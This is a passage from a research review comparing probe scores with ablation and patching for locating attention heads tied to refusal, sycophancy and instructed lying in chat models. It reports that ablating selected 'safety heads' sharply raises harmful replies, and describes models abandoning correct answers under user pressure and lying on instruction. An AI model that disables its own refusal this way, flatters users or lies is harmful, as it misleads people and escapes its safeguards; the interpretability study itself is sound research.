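Zhou and colleagues studied Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B, two chat models built on the Llama 2 base model. For each harmful request, they ablated one head at a time and scored it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after:

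$$\sum_{v} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{p_{-h}(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the normal probability of token $v$, and $p_{-h}(v)$ is its probability without head $h$. The score is zero if nothing changes and grows as the two sets of probabilities diverge. It counts every change, including a switch from "I cannot" to "Sorry", so a high score alone does not show that a head supports refusal.

The models' answers are better evidence. When Zhou and colleagues ablated the top-scoring head for each request, the share of harmful replies rose from 4% to 64% in Llama-2-7B-chat and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna-7B. They also ablated each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B-chat separately. Most made a negligible difference, so the rise depended on which head was removed. Scores on general question-answering and reasoning tests fell only slightly after the safety heads were ablated, so the harmful replies were not due to a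 general breakdown of the model.

It is less clear what these heads normally contribute, because the results depended heavily on the type of ablation. One type makes a head attend equally to all earlier tokens, and the other shrinks its output almost to nothing. The top ten heads under each type overlapped very little. When Zhou and colleagues ranked heads over a whole dataset and ablated a small group, equalising attention raised the share of harmful replies by an average of 63 to 68 percentage points, depending on the test set. Shrinking the outputs raised it by 0 to 2 points.

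They conclude that safety heads work by picking out important information from the request, and that redundancy in the model can hide the loss of a head's output. This is plausible, but spreading a head's attention evenly, like zero ablation, may give later layers unfamiliar inputs. That could disrupt refusal even if the model could do without the head's usual output. The two groups also contained different heads, because each type of ablation produced its own ranking. Testing the same heads with both types of ablation would help separate these explanations.

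Zhou and colleagues also put the base model's attention weights into an aligned model, leaving its other weights unchanged, and the combined model was almost as safe as the aligned one. The top safety heads of Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B also overlapped considerably. Both results suggest that attention's part in refusal comes largely from the base model, which is consistent with Weng and colleagues' finding that post-training mainly strengthens what MLPs write.

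### When one probe both chooses the heads and judges the result

Yin and colleagues studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a linear probe to predict refusal from the residual stream in the last layer. In poorly aligned models, the probe's score stayed high during the reasoning and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. To find the heads behind this drop, they calculated

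$$s^{l,h} = w^{\top} W_O^{l,h}\, a^{l,h} + b$$

at those tokens, where $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and constant. They call the heads with strongly negative scores "refusal suppression heads".

This score measures how far a head pushes the residual stream along the probe's direction, whereas a probe score usually measures how well a probe can decode refusal from the head's output. It is calculated as though every head's output reached the last layer unchanged. It involves no intervention, although Yin and colleagues describe it as a measure of causal impact.

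They then ablated these heads and applied the same probe again. With the top 10% ablated, the refusal score more than doubled. Most of that increase could follow from the way they chose the heads. The last-layer stream is a sum that includes every head's output, so if normalisation is ignored, ablating a set of heads $S$ changes the probe's logit by

$$-\sum_{(l,h) \in S} w^{\top} W_O^{l,h}\, a^{l,h} + \text{(effect of changes in later layers)}$$

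The researchers chose heads for which $w^{\top} W_O^{l,h} a^{l,h}$ is very negative, so the first part has to be positive. Suppose the probe's logit is −1, which corresponds to a refusal score of 0.27, and five chosen heads contribute −0.3 each. If the outputs of later layers don't change, removing the heads simply subtracts their contributions, which raises the logit to 0.5 and more than doubles the score, to 0.62.

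The same thing would happen with a direction unrelated to refusal. If a researcher picked a random direction and ablated the heads that push hardest against it, the stream would move along that direction. An increase in the probe's score therefore shows mainly that later layers did not cancel the change, through self-repair or otherwise. It does not show that the heads suppress refusal.

Son and colleagues' test of individual heads has the same weakness. They compared prompts that a model refuses with matched prompts that it answers, and scored each head by

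$$\hat{d}^{\top} W_O^{l,h}\, \delta^{l,h}$$

where $\delta^{l,h}$ is the difference between the head's average outputs on the two kinds of prompt and $\hat{d}$ is a refusal direction of length 1. This has the same form as the attribution-patching estimate, but with a refusal direction in place of the gradient of the model's behaviour.

In refusal-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, ablating the five heads with the highest scores reduced the residual stream's component along the shared refusal direction by more than ablating random heads did. Patching the same five heads into runs on answerable prompts increased that component by more than patching random heads did. These comparisons show that the effect doesn't come from ablating or patching just any heads. But they don't remove the circularity, because heads chosen for their large contribution along a direction should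 change that component more than random heads do, whatever the direction represents.

Son and colleagues claim only that the heads are consistently associated with the direction. To test behaviour, they steered the whole residual stream along the refusal directions for each type of refusal. The models then refused more prompts that they would normally answer, with the largest increase in Llama and the smallest in Gemma. This is evidence that the directions affect refusal, but not that the five heads do.

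Yin and colleagues also graded the model's answers, which avoids the circularity. When they ablated 3% of heads, fewer than 10% of replies were harmful. Before any changes, two of the models they studied gave harmful replies to 31% and 32% of the requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set. These results are much stronger evidence than the probe's score that the chosen heads work against refusal.

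The lack of random heads still matters here. Yin and colleagues warn that ablating many heads can make a model's writing collapse, so they removed at most 3% when they graded answers. A meaningless reply is not harmful, so such damage would look like an improvement in safety. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, were looking for a rise in harmful replies, and meaningless text would have made that rise look smaller.

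Yan and colleagues chose heads without using a probe, which avoided circularity at that step. When Qwen3-4B answers without reasoning, the space reserved for reasoning is empty. They looked for heads that shift their attention to this empty space when the model receives a harmful request. Ablating those heads lowered the score from a refusal probe by more than ablating the same number of random heads in each layer. Matching by layer makes this a better control than random heads from anywhere in the model. Yan and colleagues describe the result as a fall in refusal rates, but they measured what a probe could decode, not how often the model refused.

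### Does a refusal probe detect refusal or harm?

Yin and colleagues' probe is hard to interpret for the same reason as Zhang and colleagues' classifiers. The refusals all came from harmful requests in one dataset, and the other examples all came from harmless requests in another. The probe could therefore have reached its validation accuracy of over 95% by detecting harm, or the difference between the datasets, instead of refusal. Its high score during the reasoning might then mean that the model still recognises harm, not that it is about to refuse.

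Son and colleagues separated harm from refusal by including refusals of harmless questions. They built 213 sets of four similar prompts. In one set, the prompts are requests for the phone number of a fictional character, a resident of the user's building, the Library of Congress, and the building's management office. A model should decline the first because the number doesn't exist and the second to protect the resident's privacy, but it should answer the other two.

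For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the average residual stream on the matching answerable prompts from the average on refused prompts. At the layer where the two differences were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models tested. The shared direction can't simply represent harm, because asking for a fictional character's number harms nobody. It may not represent only refusal either, because the answerable prompts tend to ask about real, public or legitimate things, and a direction for that property would also appear in both comparisons.

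They also trained probes on one kind of refusal and tested them on the other. Probes trained on safety refusals were 80% to 86% accurate on refusals due to missing knowledge, but probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals. So a probe trained on refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones can detect a signal that is not specific to harm. This makes it more plausible that Yin and colleagues' probe detected refusal, although they trained it on different models and less closely matched prompts.

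Yan and colleagues used a more direct method, holding harm constant. They trained one probe to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and another to separate harmful requests that Qwen3-4B refused from those it fulfilled. When the model answered without reasoning, both distinctions were visible in its activations. When it reasoned first, harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separable, but the signals for refusal and fulfilment overlapped within the reasoning. The model also gave harmful replies more often when it reasoned (22.9% compared with 15.4%).

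Yan and colleagues averaged the probe scores over many reasoning tokens, which could have blurred a refusal signal that appeared at only a few of them. Even so, the model's harm signal evidently could stay clear while its refusal signal became much harder to read. Scoring every head with both a harm probe and a refusal probe, then ablating each head in turn and grading the answers, would test whether the same split exists between heads.

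## Do the rankings agree for lying and sycophancy?

The rankings partly agree. In models with up to 8 billion parameters, the heads whose outputs differ most between true and false claims tend to have larger effects when researchers patch them. Ablating a group of these heads can also change how often a model gives in to a user. In models with 70 billion parameters, patching such a group still has an effect, but ablating it does not have the expected one.

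A model is sycophantic when it goes along with a user's view at the expense of accuracy. In an example from Genadi and colleagues, a user asks whether T. rex lived closer in time to Stegosaurus or to humans. The model correctly answers "humans". The user says "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model apologises and switches to Stegosaurus.

### Steering heads with high probe accuracy

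Genadi and colleagues define the sycophancy rate as the share of correct first answers that a model abandons when challenged. In Gemma-3-4B, a linear probe for this behaviour reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer of the residual stream and 97.3% at the best MLP layer. Despite these high accuracies, steering worked best at a few attention heads. The researchers chose these heads by probe accuracy and pushed them along the direction of the probe's weights.

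| Where they steered | Accuracy after challenge, Gemma-3-4B | Accuracy after challenge, Llama-3.2-3B | Sycophancy rate, Gemma-3-4B | Sycophancy rate, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 42.6% | 37.2% | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Heads, probe direction | 53.6% | 49.3% | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Heads, random direction | 42.7% | 39.0% | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 46.9% | 39.0% | 41.2% | 44.2% |
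| MLPs, probe direction | 39.6% | 39.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |

The result is more convincing for Llama than for Gemma. Multiplying the accuracy of first answers by the share of correct answers that the model kept after the challenge gives the share of questions it got right both times. In Llama, steering the heads raised this share from 25% to 38%, which accounts for the whole gain in accuracy. In Gemma, the share rose only from 31% to 36%, so more than half of the 11-point gain in accuracy came from questions that the model first got wrong and then corrected.

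The experiment compares the chosen heads with MLPs and the residual stream, but not with other heads. The random-direction control changes the vector but not the location, so random heads, or heads with high patching scores, might have worked just as well. Wang and Veitch's results for truthfulness make this plausible.

It is also unclear what the probes detected. In the paper's example pair, the sycophantic and non-sycophantic dialogues are identical up to the model's second reply, and the sycophantic reply opens with an apology. A probe could therefore reach high accuracy by recognising the apology. The 32 heads with the highest probe accuracy did attend mostly to the user's doubt and the model's apologetic words, while the 32 with the lowest accuracy spread their attention over the whole dialogue.

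### Write norms and patching

Pandey compared a score for what each head encodes with a causal score, in twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey ranked heads by write norm, the average change in what a head adds to the residual stream. The sycophancy prompts state an answer to a trivia question and ask "Am I correct?", and the two classes are wrong and right answers. The prompts for what Pandey calls lying ask whether a statement is true or false, and the two classes are false and true statements. In both cases, the labels don't depend on the model's reply.

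The top heads for lying and sycophancy were largely the same, with 40% to 87% of them appearing on both lists (median 67%). Both lists rank heads by the same score, so this overlap doesn't show whether different kinds of score agree.

In three models, Pandey also patched every head individually, which allows the two kinds of score to be compared. The correlations between write norm and patching effect were 0.53 to 0.61 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.41 to 0.47 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.56 to 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. Write norm therefore accounts for only 17% to 37% of the variation in patching effects, so Pandey's conclusion that patching reproduces the write-norm ranking is too strong. Noise may have lowered the correlations, since Pandey used only 30 pairs of prompts for two of the three models. Write norm is still a useful guide to which heads have causal effects, but it is a poor substitute for measuring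 those effects.

The choice of score also changed the conclusion about whether sycophancy and lying share heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the write-norm rankings for the two behaviors shared 21 of their top 32 heads, but the patching rankings shared only 3 of their top 15. In the two smaller models, the patching rankings shared 10 and 11 of their top 15.

Pandey silenced 13 of Gemma-2-2B's 208 heads together by setting their outputs to zero, choosing heads near the top of both write-norm rankings. The model's rate of agreement with false claims rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on factual statements hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. These heads seem to carry a signal that a claim is wrong, and that signal normally keeps the model from agreeing with the user. As a control, Pandey intervened on random heads with output matrices of the same size, which shifted the model's preference between agreeing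 and disagreeing by 0.61 logits, compared with 3.91 for the chosen heads.

So in this model, a score computed without intervention identified a group of heads that strongly affects behaviour. But the score couldn't have predicted the direction of the effect, because it is a length and has no sign. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the 25 shared heads lowered sycophancy by 61 points instead of raising it. That model's factual accuracy was 50% both before and after, the rate expected from guessing on balanced true-or-false questions, so the unchanged accuracy is not evidence that the model's knowledge was intact.

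### Redundancy at 70 billion parameters

In larger models, patching and ablating the shared heads gave different results. Pandey patched the heads' outputs from clean runs into corrupted ones and measured how much of the gap between the runs this closed. Separately, Pandey mean-ablated the same heads. Positive numbers in the table indicate effects in the expected direction.

| Model | Patching shared heads | Patching random heads | Mean-ablating shared heads | Mean-ablating random heads |
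|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19.4% | 1.0% | 12.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.1% | 0.7% | −5.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.2% | −3.4% | −20.1% | −3.4% |

The heads passed both tests in Mistral-7B but only the patching test in the two 70-billion-parameter models. Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised the rate of sycophantic agreement by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B. This removes the signal regardless of which component wrote it, so the result suggests that the models use the signal but does not show that these heads supply it.

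Pandey's explanation is redundancy. The shared heads make up about 1% of each model, and other components may carry the same signal. A simple example shows how this could produce all three results. Suppose five groups of heads each add 1 to a signal $s$, and later layers respond to

$$\min(s, 1)$$

On a clean prompt, $s = 5$ and the response is 1. Ablating one group leaves $s = 4$, so the response stays at 1. On a corrupted prompt, $s = 0$, and patching in one group raises the response from 0 to 1. Deleting the signal everywhere on a clean prompt lowers the response from 1 to 0.

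Under these conditions, ranking heads by ablation is nearly useless. Every head in the five groups scores zero, as do the thousands of heads unrelated to the behaviour, so the order among them reflects noise. Ranking by patching puts the heads in the five groups near the top. A probe ranking could therefore agree well with one causal ranking and not at all with another, in the same model and on the same prompts.

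Redundancy doesn't fully explain the data, though. It predicts an ablation effect near zero, but the effect in Llama-3.3-70B was −20.1%, compared with −3.4% for random heads. The reported p-value of 1.0 doesn't show that the effect was absent, because a one-sided test gives that value when an effect runs opposite to the direction tested. Some of these heads may oppose the signal in a normal run, like the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues describe.

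Mean ablation also changed Llama-3.3-70B's rate of agreement by only 3 points, which Pandey attributes to the model's low starting rate of 3.5%. Such limits are a real problem, and *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends checking that the measure has room to move and that the effect exceeds matched controls on new data. Here the measure had room to move, because the expected change was upward and removing the direction raised the rate by 27 points. Ablating several groups of heads in turn, or holding other heads at their normal outputs, would test the redundancy explanation more directly.

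There is also no causal ranking of individual heads at this size to compare with the write norms, because Pandey judged that a full patching sweep would take too much compute. Attribution patching could produce a ranking, as Pinier and colleagues showed on Llama-3.1-70B.

### One mechanism or two?

The two studies reach opposite conclusions about truth and sycophancy. Genadi and colleagues compared their sycophancy probes with the kind of probe Li and colleagues trained to detect true answers. The two kinds of probe shared about 32% of their top 32 heads, and their weights had an average cosine similarity of −0.22. Steering along the truthful direction made answers more accurate but left the sycophancy rate unchanged. Genadi and colleagues conclude that distinct, partly overlapping mechanisms control accuracy and resistance to pressure. Pandey concludes that a single set of heads serves both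 tasks and attributes the earlier result to differences in prompt format.

The figures conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Two unrelated lists of 32 heads from Gemma-3-4B's 272 would share about four heads, but these lists shared about ten. The cosine between the two directions would also be negative if they were related, because one points towards true answers and the other towards abandoning them.

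The larger difference is that Genadi and colleagues label what the model did after a challenge, while Pandey labels whether the user's claim was false. Pandey's label is almost the same as one for whether a statement is false, so a large overlap between the rankings for those two tasks is unsurprising. Pandey's control supports this reading. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were still shared when a different factual task replaced the true-or-false one, but only 5 were when the new task involved no judgement of correctness.

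Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, saying that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness and not the user's opinion. The heads may well detect a false claim in both settings, as Pandey argues, without making the model give in to the user.

### Heads that carry the user's opinion

Chen and colleagues worked in the opposite order, ranking heads by patching and then probing the highest-ranked ones. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then added a wrong opinion such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They kept the questions on which the model switched to the user's answer. They patched each head's last-token output from the run without the opinion into the run with it.

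A head could have a large effect here just because it helps to produce any answer. To identify such heads, the researchers also swapped the letters of two options, which changes the correct letter without introducing an opinion. Heads in the later layers had similar effects in both experiments (a correlation of 0.85). Some heads in earlier layers mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Patching the four strongest of these "opinion heads" together cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Ablating a single one restored up to 44 percentage points of accuracy on prompts with opinions and lowered accuracy by at most 6 points on prompts without them.

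The probe results are consistent with these findings. A probe on the opinion heads' outputs could identify which wrong answer the user had named but could not recover the correct answer well. The later heads encoded whichever answer the model was about to give. A probe for the user's answer would therefore score highly on both groups, and only the experiment with swapped letters shows that the two groups have different functions. Chen and colleagues probed only heads with large causal effects, so their results show that causally important heads can encode the relevant information, but not how many heads encode it without having an effect.

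The choice of behaviour also mattered. Eight of the top ten early heads were the same when the user's opinion came in a second turn, paraphrased the answer, or concerned a question without options. Only four were the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?", as in Genadi and colleagues' study. Several of the new heads encoded the model's original correct answer and seem to suppress it. A probe for the wrong answer could miss these heads, even though patching shows they help cause the reversal.

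### Small sets of heads for instructed lying

Researchers have also found small groups of heads that matter when a prompt tells a model to lie. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) gave LLaMA-2-70b-chat true-or-false statements with instructions to answer either honestly or falsely. They patched head outputs from the honest run into the lying run and found the largest effect in layers 19 to 23. They then left one head at a time out of the patch and kept the 46 heads whose omission lowered accuracy on 50 statements.

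Patching those 46 heads raised the lying model's accuracy on scientific facts from 4.4% to 83.0%. Patching every head in the five layers raised it to only 64%, perhaps because some heads counteract the change. The 46 are 0.9% of the model's heads, but the search covered only the 320 heads in those layers, so this doesn't show that the other 99% are irrelevant.

Campbell and colleagues also trained a truth probe on each head under the honest prompt and tested it under the lying prompt. Some probes in the earlier layers were still about 90% accurate, but after about layer 23, accuracy fell as low as 10%. Reversing the answers of a probe with 10% accuracy would make it 90% accurate, so the model still encoded whether the statement was true, but in the opposite direction. Probes and patching therefore pointed to the same layers. An ordinary probe score would not have shown the change, though,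 because a probe trained and tested under the lying prompt would learn the reversed direction.

The result also depended heavily on which tokens were patched. Patching the last 25 tokens gave the 83.0% figure, while patching only the last token gave 8.8%. The probes used only the last token, so even a perfect probe ranking would have described outputs that had little effect by themselves.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, used a greedy search to ablate heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They zeroed the head whose removal most reduced instructed lying, kept it off, and repeated the search. With 12 of the 1,024 heads off, the model gave false answers about as rarely as when it was not told to lie. This method can find a backup head that becomes important once another head is off, but it would still miss two heads that duplicate each other.

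Huan and colleagues compared layers and did not rank heads by probe accuracy. In layers 10 to 15, a single direction separated lying from honest prompts in all 200 of their pairs, and interventions in about the same layers disrupted lying most. But the signal along these directions was stronger in layers 15 to 30, where the researchers think the model refines a lie it has already formed, so ranking layers by signal strength would have favoured the later ones.

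Both studies used prompts that told the model to lie, so some of the heads they found may carry the instruction and have no role in unprompted lies. Huan and colleagues found that blocking attention to words such as "lie" and "deceive" in the prompt also disrupted the lying.

### When the rankings should agree

Probe scores and patching scores should rank heads similarly when the probe's label and the patch come from the same contrast at the same tokens, and when later layers use most of the difference that the contrast makes to each head's output. For probe scores to agree with an ablation ranking, there must also be few other components that supply the same signal. Both comparisons need a measure of behaviour that has room to change.

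Chen and colleagues' experiment with stated opinions comes closest to meeting these conditions. Their paired prompts differ only in the opinion, both methods use the last token, and the early heads with the strongest patching effects encode the user's answer. Pandey also uses one contrast for both scores in small models. The agreement there may be only moderate because write norm ignores how strongly later layers respond to what a head writes. The 70-billion-parameter models seem to fail the redundancy condition, and in them patching the shared heads still has an effect but ablating them no longer does. Campbell and colleagues probe and patch different tokens. The refusal studies often train probes on harm labels, though the behaviour they study is refusal.

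A behaviour can also be easy to decode and steer even when the heads that produce it contribute equally to other behaviours. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, used personas to make Gemma-2-9B-it sycophantic in three ways: out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. Probes on the residual stream distinguished the three perfectly from layer 14 onwards. Adding a few directions for approval-seeking to a neutral run reproduced 98% of that persona's effect on behaviour. But of the 96 heads the researchers ablated, none mattered specifically for approval-seeking, while 26 mattered specifically for warmth.

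These cases are a weak test of the conditions because the conditions are partly based on them. A stronger test would rank every head by probe accuracy, patching and ablation on the same prompts, in models of increasing size from one family. If redundancy grows with model size, the probe ranking's agreement with the ablation ranking should fall faster than its agreement with the patching ranking.

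## What may a researcher conclude from each kind of evidence?

A high probe score shows that a head's output contains the probed information, and a high causal score shows that one intervention on that output changed the model's behaviour. Researchers often go further and claim that a head carries a particular variable, or that it is where the model produces a behaviour. Each of these claims needs its own test and a control that rules out a less interesting explanation.

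| Claim about the head | Test | Control | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its output contains the information in linear form | Linear probe on new examples | Classifier that sees only surface features of the text; prompts that separate the label from its correlates | Accuracy falls to the control's level once the correlates are balanced |
| The behaviour needs the head | Ablation, alone and together with possible backups | Random heads from the same layers; unrelated tasks | The behaviour survives, or unrelated tasks suffer just as much |
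| Its output is enough to restore the behaviour | Patching from a clean run into a corrupted one | Patches from other corrupted prompts; random heads from the same layers | The behaviour does not return, or the controls restore it equally well |
| A researcher can change the behaviour through the head | Steering | Random vectors of the same length; checks of fluency and other abilities | Even an optimised vector fails, or works only by damaging the model's writing |
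| Its output carries this particular variable | Patching into a different prompt | Source prompts with the same value of the variable, or with the same answer | The controls change the answer as much as the real patch |
| The head is where the model produces the behaviour | Ablation and patching at this head and at others, with changes of natural size | Heads from the same layers, with equally good vectors | Other heads do as well, or the behaviour changes while this head's output stays the same |

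*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) stresses that a model can contain a variable to which an attribution method gives no weight, that disturbing a variable with weight can have no effect, and that disturbing a variable can have an effect even if the model doesn't use it. The paper calls for controls specific to the variable, since a control for whether anything changed can't show whether the change involved that variable.

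*Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a component as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. A successful patch doesn't show sufficiency in this sense, because the rest of the model is still running, so it supports only the weaker claim in the table.

### Four tests on the same heads

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) applied four of these tests to heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The models answered short questions from five families: arithmetic, comparisons between numbers, properties such as odd or even, dates, and clock times. They also answered factual questions for comparison.

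To test whether each head was necessary, Quirke set its output to zero and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell. A head's selectivity was the fall in one family minus the largest fall in any other, so a head scored zero if zeroing it hurt every family equally. Quirke then built a set of five selective heads for each model and family. Of the 18 sets, including those for factual questions, 13 were cleanly selective, two also caused broader damage when zeroed, and three failed.

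In the decodability test, a simple classifier used the combined outputs of each set of heads to identify which family a question came from, with 76% to 93% accuracy. But random heads from the same layers separated the families as well as the selected heads or better. The heads selected by ablation were therefore not unusually readable, and high accuracy on this test was weak evidence that a head had a special role.

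For same-prompt repair, Quirke ablated a head and then restored its normal output at some of the tokens. If $D$ is the damage to the correct answer's log-probability, the share repaired is

$$\frac{D_{\text{ablated}} - D_{\text{restored}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}}$$

A large repair from the prompt's tokens means that the model depends on the head while processing the question, and a large repair from the answer's tokens means that it depends on the head while producing the answer.

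The last test, cross-prompt transfer, is the most demanding. Quirke copied a head's output from a source question into a similar target question that needed a different computation. If the output carries the computation, the model should switch to the source's computation. Quirke required the top answer to change, not just a rise in probability, and the change had to exceed what the controls produced.

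### A head for clock times

In Qwen, head 0 in layer 0 looked very promising. It was the leading head in a set of five tested on questions that asked what time it would be some number of hours before or after a given time. Ablating all five heads lowered the correct answer's log-probability by 1.875, which makes the answer about 6.5 times less likely. The largest fall in any other family of questions was 0.486. Restoring head 0's output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%.

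Quirke then copied this head's output from an addition question into a subtraction question. The log-probability of the source's answer rose by 1.209, making it about 3.4 times more likely. This rise alone doesn't show that the patch transferred addition, because the rise was even larger, at 1.338, in a control where the source and target required the same computation. Other candidate answers also became more likely, including impossible ones. The patch carried over general information about the source question, with no sign of the operation itself.

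This is unsurprising because the head is in layer 0, the first layer, where it has access only to the original token vectors. Its output is little more than a blend of the question's words, and the model could need that blend to process the question even if the head does nothing specific to addition. Quirke also gives no figure for how well a probe could tell addition from subtraction at this head. The decodability test may have detected different information from what the transfer test was meant to move.

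Other heads gave similar results. In eight representative cases, some with one head and some with several, restoring outputs at the prompt's tokens repaired more than 80% of the damage, but none passed the transfer test. In five cases the probability of the source's answer fell or barely changed, and in the other three the controls had comparable effects.

These results show that a head can pass the first three tests and fail the fourth, but the heads that fail may still carry the variable. When Quirke patches one head, the rest of the model still has the target question's wording, and the patched signal may be too weak to outweigh it. A head that carries part of the operation could therefore fail the fourth test.

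Quirke had no matching positive control to show whether the test can detect a transferable operation in such conditions. Adding a function vector to a Qwen prompt that did not specify the task raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, and the head patches were tested in this harder situation. Quirke also trained three tiny transformers to add and subtract. In one of them, adding a direction to the residual stream produced the other operation's answer 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best control. This shows that an override is possible in principle, but the experiment did not use a large model or intervene on a single head.

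Quirke also ran the full set of transfer controls in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation family. Each family had only 25 questions, and the transfer effects have no confidence intervals.

### How a patch can use a dormant route

Even a patch that changes the answer exactly as expected can mislead, especially if the researcher patches only one direction of an activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda demonstrate this with a tiny network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. The network turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes its output as

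$$0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3 = x$$

Only the third hidden number carries the signal. The first is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output, and the second is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it were not always zero.

Suppose a researcher patches along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$. The hidden states differ by $(4, 0, 4)$, and the part of this difference along the direction is $(2, 2, 0)$. Adding it to $(1, 0, 1)$ gives $(3, 2, 1)$, so the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching the third number would give the same output, but here the third number has not changed. The difference in the disconnected first number caused the patch to activate the dormant second number.

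Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small when the model had to complete a sentence with "Mary" or "John". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer in the desired way. They applied it to the MLP in layer 8, which had seemed unimportant for this task, and to the residual stream just after that layer. A matrix maps the MLP's 3,072 hidden activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations can't affect the rest of the model.

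The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. At 100%, the lead is gone.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(No part of the residual stream is fully disconnected, so there they removed the part that the name movers' queries ignore.)

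The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. The researchers could also find a direction with a strong effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. Because such an effect can appear without learned weights, it is poor evidence that the MLP had learned to carry the names' positions.

Patching a head's whole output avoids much of this problem because the researcher doesn't select a direction. A head's output matrix also turns a short vector into a longer one, so unlike the MLP's matrix, it need not discard anything. The problem returns when a researcher steers a head or patches only a probe's direction within it. A related problem can arise with whole heads. Makelov and colleagues point out that their illusion can also be described as two signals that normally cancel, where the patch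 changes only one of them. If two heads cancel this way, patching one of them has an effect that the pair never has in an ordinary run.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the developers of DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They consider such effects to be facts about how networks spread information across many numbers. They argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it can reject a correct explanation.

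The example is the third number in the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction is $(0, 0, 1)$. Removing the part that can't affect the output leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which makes the correct direction look like an illusion.

This result depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Patching along a direction normally means scaling its vector to length 1, which returns the output to 5. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but here it removes the loss. Their broader point still holds, because the test can't separate the two directions in this network. The illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, and without rescaling it gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the correct direction's output. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here,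 since rotating the hidden numbers makes the two directions swap roles.

The whole-MLP patch and the random weights support the same conclusion about GPT-2 as that test. Wu and colleagues object that the MLP direction changed the model's prediction in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a null result. Others argue that reducing the lead by 46.7% is a large effect for one component, since three such components could reverse the answer. Both sides are right about their own measure, because the direction has a real effect on the lead but does not control the answer.

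Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a separate experiment on factual recall. Each direction in that experiment was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so training may only have found a direction that produces one particular answer. This objection does not apply to the name task, where the test sentences used new names and templates.

### Comparing a learned patch with the whole activation

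In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare a learned patch with a patch of the whole residual-stream state at the same place. They prove that if a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In GPT-2's MLP, patching the learned direction has an effect of 46.7% and patching the whole activation has an effect of −8%, which would imply an effect of about −55% for the rest.

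In six small models, patching only the direction learned by distributed alignment search (DAS) had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At one verb in a movie review, patching the whole state moved the answer 9% as far as changing the entire input did, while patching the learned direction moved it 86% as far. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze the attention patterns in later layers, the learned direction's effect fell to 9%, which shows that it had worked mainly by changing where later heads attended.

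The training objective explains most of the excess. DAS usually rewards a larger effect, so it selects directions that overshoot the whole-state effect. When the researchers instead trained a direction to match that effect, it came close. They recommend reporting the whole-state effect beside any learned one and repeating the learned patch with attention frozen.

Comparing the effect of patching a direction with the effect of patching the whole state takes little compute and is a useful check on the effect's size, but it does not identify the variable. In the tiny network, the illusory direction would pass this check because it has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state. In GPT-2's residual stream, the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as faithful has a larger effect than patching the whole state.

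### Does only intervention show importance?

Tiwari and colleagues argue that establishing causal relevance requires intervention. They are right that probing isn't enough, since a probe's accuracy and weights don't show what later layers do with a signal. But removing an important head can have little effect if backup components compensate for it, and a large effect doesn't show which variable the intervention changed.

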